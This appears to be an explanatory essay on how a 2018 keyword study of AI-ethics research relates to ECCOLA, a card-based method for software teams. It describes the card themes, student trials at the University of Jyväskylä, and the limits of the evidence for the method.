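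Both fields now study transparency, but for different purposes. Ethics researchers ask whether people affected by an automated decision get an explanation they can act on. Safety researchers more often examine a model's internal workings to understand, monitor and control it. After the car crash, an ethics researcher might ask what the manufacturer could usefully tell the victim's family, while a safety researcher might look for the part of the network that misclassified a person as a shadow.

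Machine ethics, the most common keyword of 2018, is not one of the broad categories. The closest is normative and moral reasoning, which covers research on human preferences, norms and conflicts between values.

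## How the study relates to the ECCOLA method

ECCOLA is a deck of 21 cards that prompts software teams to think about ethics while they build an AI system. Vakkuri, Abrahamsson and their colleagues began work on it in the second half of 2018, soon after the keyword study. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020) presented the method at a software engineering conference, and Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021) described a later version in a journal article. Both papers are titled *ECCOLA*. The keyword study and ECCOLA share two authors and a purpose, but there is little evidence that the keywords influenced the cards.

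### How a team uses the cards

The cards cover eight themes, such as transparency, fairness and data. Each card explains why an issue matters, suggests what to do about it and gives a practical example, with space for notes. The team answers the questions on the cards itself, because the authors think few ethical questions have a clearly correct answer.

In each sprint, as agile teams call their short work cycles, a team using ECCOLA goes through three steps:

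1. **Prepare:** the team chooses the cards that matter for the coming work and notes why it left others out.
2. **Review:** team members keep the chosen cards at hand and write on them what they did and discussed.
3. **Evaluate:** they check that they took the actions they had planned, then revise the selection for the next sprint.

In one workshop, researchers used ECCOLA to design a system for monitoring the spread of COVID-19. A team building such a system might choose the card on privacy and data when deciding how long to store people's locations. It might write on the card that it chose two weeks, and why, so that anyone who later questioned the decision could look up the reasons. This written record is what the group means by transparency of development.

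### The case for calling the study groundwork

The keyword study is the first of the five articles in Vakkuri's (2022) dissertation, and the ECCOLA article is the last. Of the three between them, two are about how companies treat AI ethics and one tests an existing ethics tool. The articles move from the concepts academics used, to what developers were doing, to a method for developers. The dissertation's abstract describes a focus on tools that turn "philosophical thinking tools and principles" into development practices, which is close to the 2018 proposal that philosophers and engineers should define shared concepts as a framework for practice.

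However, the order is only weak evidence of influence, because Vakkuri put the dissertation together in 2022 and it shows how the work fitted together in hindsight. The abstract singles out only the article on ECCOLA.

Abrahamsson (2019) also listed the keyword study first among the group's results in the slides for a talk that November, perhaps only because it was the oldest.

### The sources the group named

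Neither ECCOLA paper cites the keyword study. This is a telling omission in the 2021 paper, which cites five earlier papers with Vakkuri as first author and points to the group's past publications as a trail of how the method developed. Two of the group's 2019 papers, the one on the research framework and the one on the existing ethics tool, don't cite it either. Researchers can of course leave out work that influenced them, but Vakkuri and colleagues gave a detailed account of where ECCOLA came from. They named four main sources:

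- **The RESOLVEDD strategy**, a nine-step procedure from business ethics for making ethical decisions at work. It gave ECCOLA the practice of writing decisions down.
- **The Essence theory of software engineering**, which offers a common language for describing how teams work. Its users describe methods on cards, so ECCOLA became a deck of cards.
- ***Ethically Aligned Design***, the IEEE guidelines, which supplied most of the ethical content of the first version.
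- **The EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI**, which the group drew on from 2019.

In the 2020 paper, Vakkuri and colleagues also named Dignum's ART principles as a main basis of the first version.

The group tried RESOLVEDD before developing ECCOLA because they had looked for a method made for AI ethics in early 2018 and found none. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) tested it with five student teams, who had to use it while they designed a futuristic product. The teams recorded their decisions and talked more about ethics, but one team called the tool "a burden for us", and none wanted to keep using it after the course. Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that developers needed a method better adapted to their work, and the group started on ECCOLA.

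The order of events also makes it unlikely that the keyword study determined ECCOLA's starting point:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | The group builds its research framework on transparency, accountability and responsibility |
| First half of 2018 | Five student teams test RESOLVEDD |
| 11 March 2018 | Vakkuri and Abrahamsson run the keyword search |
| Second half of 2018 | The group starts to develop ECCOLA |
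| Early 2019 | 27 student teams test the first three versions |
| Spring 2019 | The group stops using the Essence language and adds material from the EU guidelines |

The group dated the framework from memory two years later. The published version cites newer work, including the 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, so the group must have updated some details. But the three principles were already available in Dignum's 2017 paper, and the keyword count would have been an odd reason to choose them, since only one of them, responsibility, was on the keyword list.

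The framework's connection to the cards is much clearer. In the 2019 paper on the framework, Vakkuri and colleagues proposed turning its principles into "alphas", the Essence term for things a team works on and whose progress it can measure. The first version of ECCOLA treated transparency, accountability and responsibility as alphas.

### Card themes and keyword categories

If the keyword study had supplied ECCOLA's content, the eight themes should resemble the nine keyword categories. They have little in common. This table gives the closest recurring keywords for each theme, which is partly a matter of judgement:

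| ECCOLA theme | Cards | Closest recurring keywords in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 1 | None |
| Transparency | 6 | None |
| Safety and security | 3 | None |
| Fairness | 2 | None |
| Data | 2 | None |
| Agency and oversight | 2 | Autonomy |
| Wellbeing | 2 | None |
| Accountability | 3 | Responsibility, regulation |

Sixteen of the 21 cards belong to themes with no close match in the study. "Human rights" is somewhat related to fairness and wellbeing, but it is much broader than either. The agency and oversight theme is more likely about people's control over the machine, as in the EU guidelines, than about "moral agency".

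Some of the mismatch comes from a difference in purpose. Several keyword categories, such as robotics and autonomous vehicles, are kinds of technology, but the group wanted cards that would work for any AI system.

The group deliberately left out machine ethics, the most common keyword. Its research framework used Dignum's three categories: ethics by design (building ethical reasoning into a system), ethics in design (methods for developing systems) and ethics for design (standards and codes of conduct for the people involved). The group chose to work on the last two. Machine ethics falls mostly under the first, so it was outside the framework from the start.

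ECCOLA also has no theme for moral status, personhood or consciousness. This makes sense because teams use it from sprint to sprint to guide decisions such as what data to collect, and they can hardly settle in a sprint whether a machine could be wronged.

Existential risk, superintelligence and value alignment are missing from the themes too. In 2021 Vakkuri and colleagues wrote that advanced general AI could not be achieved without further progress, and they contrasted ethical problems in existing systems with an older debate about hypothetical futures. Omitting these topics suited the companies they worked with, but it makes the themes of little direct help to a team mainly worried about a highly capable system pursuing the wrong goals.

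ECCOLA has themes for transparency, fairness and oversight, so it matches the topics Vakkuri and Abrahamsson noticed were missing in 2018 better than the keywords they found. They may have remembered those missing topics when they designed the cards, but the IEEE and EU guidelines cover the same subjects and are enough to explain the choice of themes.

Responsibility was a recurring keyword in the review and one of the three alphas in the first version of ECCOLA, but it is not one of the method's eight themes.

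### What 27 student teams did with the cards

The largest test described in the two ECCOLA papers took place in early 2019, on a systems development course at the University of Jyväskylä. The 27 teams had to come up with ideas to help make autonomous shipping possible. They received the cards at a lecture and could use them however they liked, writing notes on them as they worked. After a week the researchers collected the cards, improved them and gave the teams a new version, then did the same again a week later.

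The students found the first version too academic and the Essence notation confusing. The researchers cut jargon, removed the academic references and added practical examples. The teams still could not see how the cards fitted together, so the third version came with an instruction sheet.

The researchers measured use by scoring each card 0 for no notes, 1 for single words or marks, and 2 for sentences or more. They reported that 53 percent of the 27 teams (about 14) used the cards describing ethical principles, compared with an average of 75 percent (about 20) for the other cards. The most popular cards were about practical matters such as data handling, or about the project as a whole, while the least popular were about accountability and other issues specific to AI ethics.

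Vakkuri and colleagues thought the teams had found many of the principles difficult or irrelevant, even with practical examples. Simpler wording might help a team understand accountability, but it would do little for one that already understands it and sees no reason to care. The students may have had some reason not to care, since they only had to develop an idea, which would not be used to sail a ship. Similarly, teams in the RESOLVEDD test argued that they were not accountable because their products were only concepts and prototypes.

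Professional developers made the same excuse. Under the heading "Accountability", Abrahamsson quoted a remark from the group's company interviews: "It's just a prototype".

The gap between 53 and 75 percent may also exist simply because students preferred cards with activities to carry out, whatever the subject. At this stage, the key principles were things to make progress on, while other cards gave such activities.

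### Whether shared concepts were the missing piece

In 2018, Vakkuri and Abrahamsson blamed the lack of shared concepts, but the group's later research suggests that this was at most part of the problem. Vakkuri and colleagues summarized interviews with eight people at three companies that made AI software for healthcare. The developers had at least some of the concepts, since they recognized transparency as a goal and speculated about their systems' effects on society. But they did not formally pursue transparency and had no means of dealing with those effects.

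Motivation was another obstacle. The students in the RESOLVEDD test cared more about having a workable product, finishing on time and competing with the other teams. Several were frustrated that the tool gave them no right answers. They got more out of talking to each other, and then filled in the RESOLVEDD steps to meet the course requirement. These studies were small, but each suggests that clear definitions would not have been enough.

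The group responded by making ECCOLA lighter. The early versions asked teams to repeat a whole process, but the students ignored this and picked out individual cards. From the fourth version, the group let users choose which cards to use. Two members of a blockchain project tried a version adapted to their field and used an average of six cards per cycle.

Letting teams choose which cards to use makes the method easier to use, but it also lets them skip the subjects they find hardest. If developers choose as the students did, they will leave out accountability more often than data handling. Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether users made informed decisions about which cards to exclude, or whether going through all the cards would lead to more ethical consideration.

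### How good the evidence for ECCOLA is

In 2020 Vakkuri and colleagues wrote that the students' notes showed successful ethical analyses and that teams had changed their ideas as a result. But the test had no control group of teams doing the same project without the cards, so the notes cannot show how much the teams would have thought about ethics anyway.

The 2021 paper is inconsistent on whether ECCOLA increased ethical consideration compared with using no tool. Vakkuri and colleagues first acknowledged that they could not argue this from their data because they had no control groups, but a paragraph later they wrote that one could already argue it. They relied partly on the RESOLVEDD study, but all five teams in that study had to use RESOLVEDD, so it had no comparison either. They also cited their research showing that companies mostly ignored ethics, but this is a poor baseline for students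 whose teachers had just given them a lecture on ethics.

The claim that ECCOLA produces a record of ethical decisions is much better supported than the claim that it makes the resulting systems ethical, because the researchers could read the notes. They did not make the second claim, and they knew of no way to measure whether a system is ethical.

Three companies were using ECCOLA by 2021: a small maritime logistics firm, a data firm with fewer than ten employees and a multinational consultancy. They reported no trouble combining it with their agile methods, but the researchers had not yet held formal interviews or collected any of the companies' cards.

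The group has continued to build on ECCOLA. *How to Write Ethical User Stories?* (Halme, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2021) studies its effect on user stories, which are short descriptions of what a user needs from software. *Governance in ethical and trustworthy AI systems* (Agbese, Alanen and colleagues, 2023) extends it to AI governance.

Later evidence on ethics tools in general is discouraging. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) cites several reports that principles and tools have had minimal impact on professional practice. Marianna Jantunen, a co-author of the 2021 ECCOLA paper, surveyed AI developers and researchers for a 2025 dissertation and concluded that both groups still needed effective ways to build ethics into development. According to the University of Jyväskylä's *Dissertation* announcement, respondents' concerns included privacy, self-determination and bias against groups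 such as women. These concerns are much closer to ECCOLA's themes than to the 2018 review's most common keywords.
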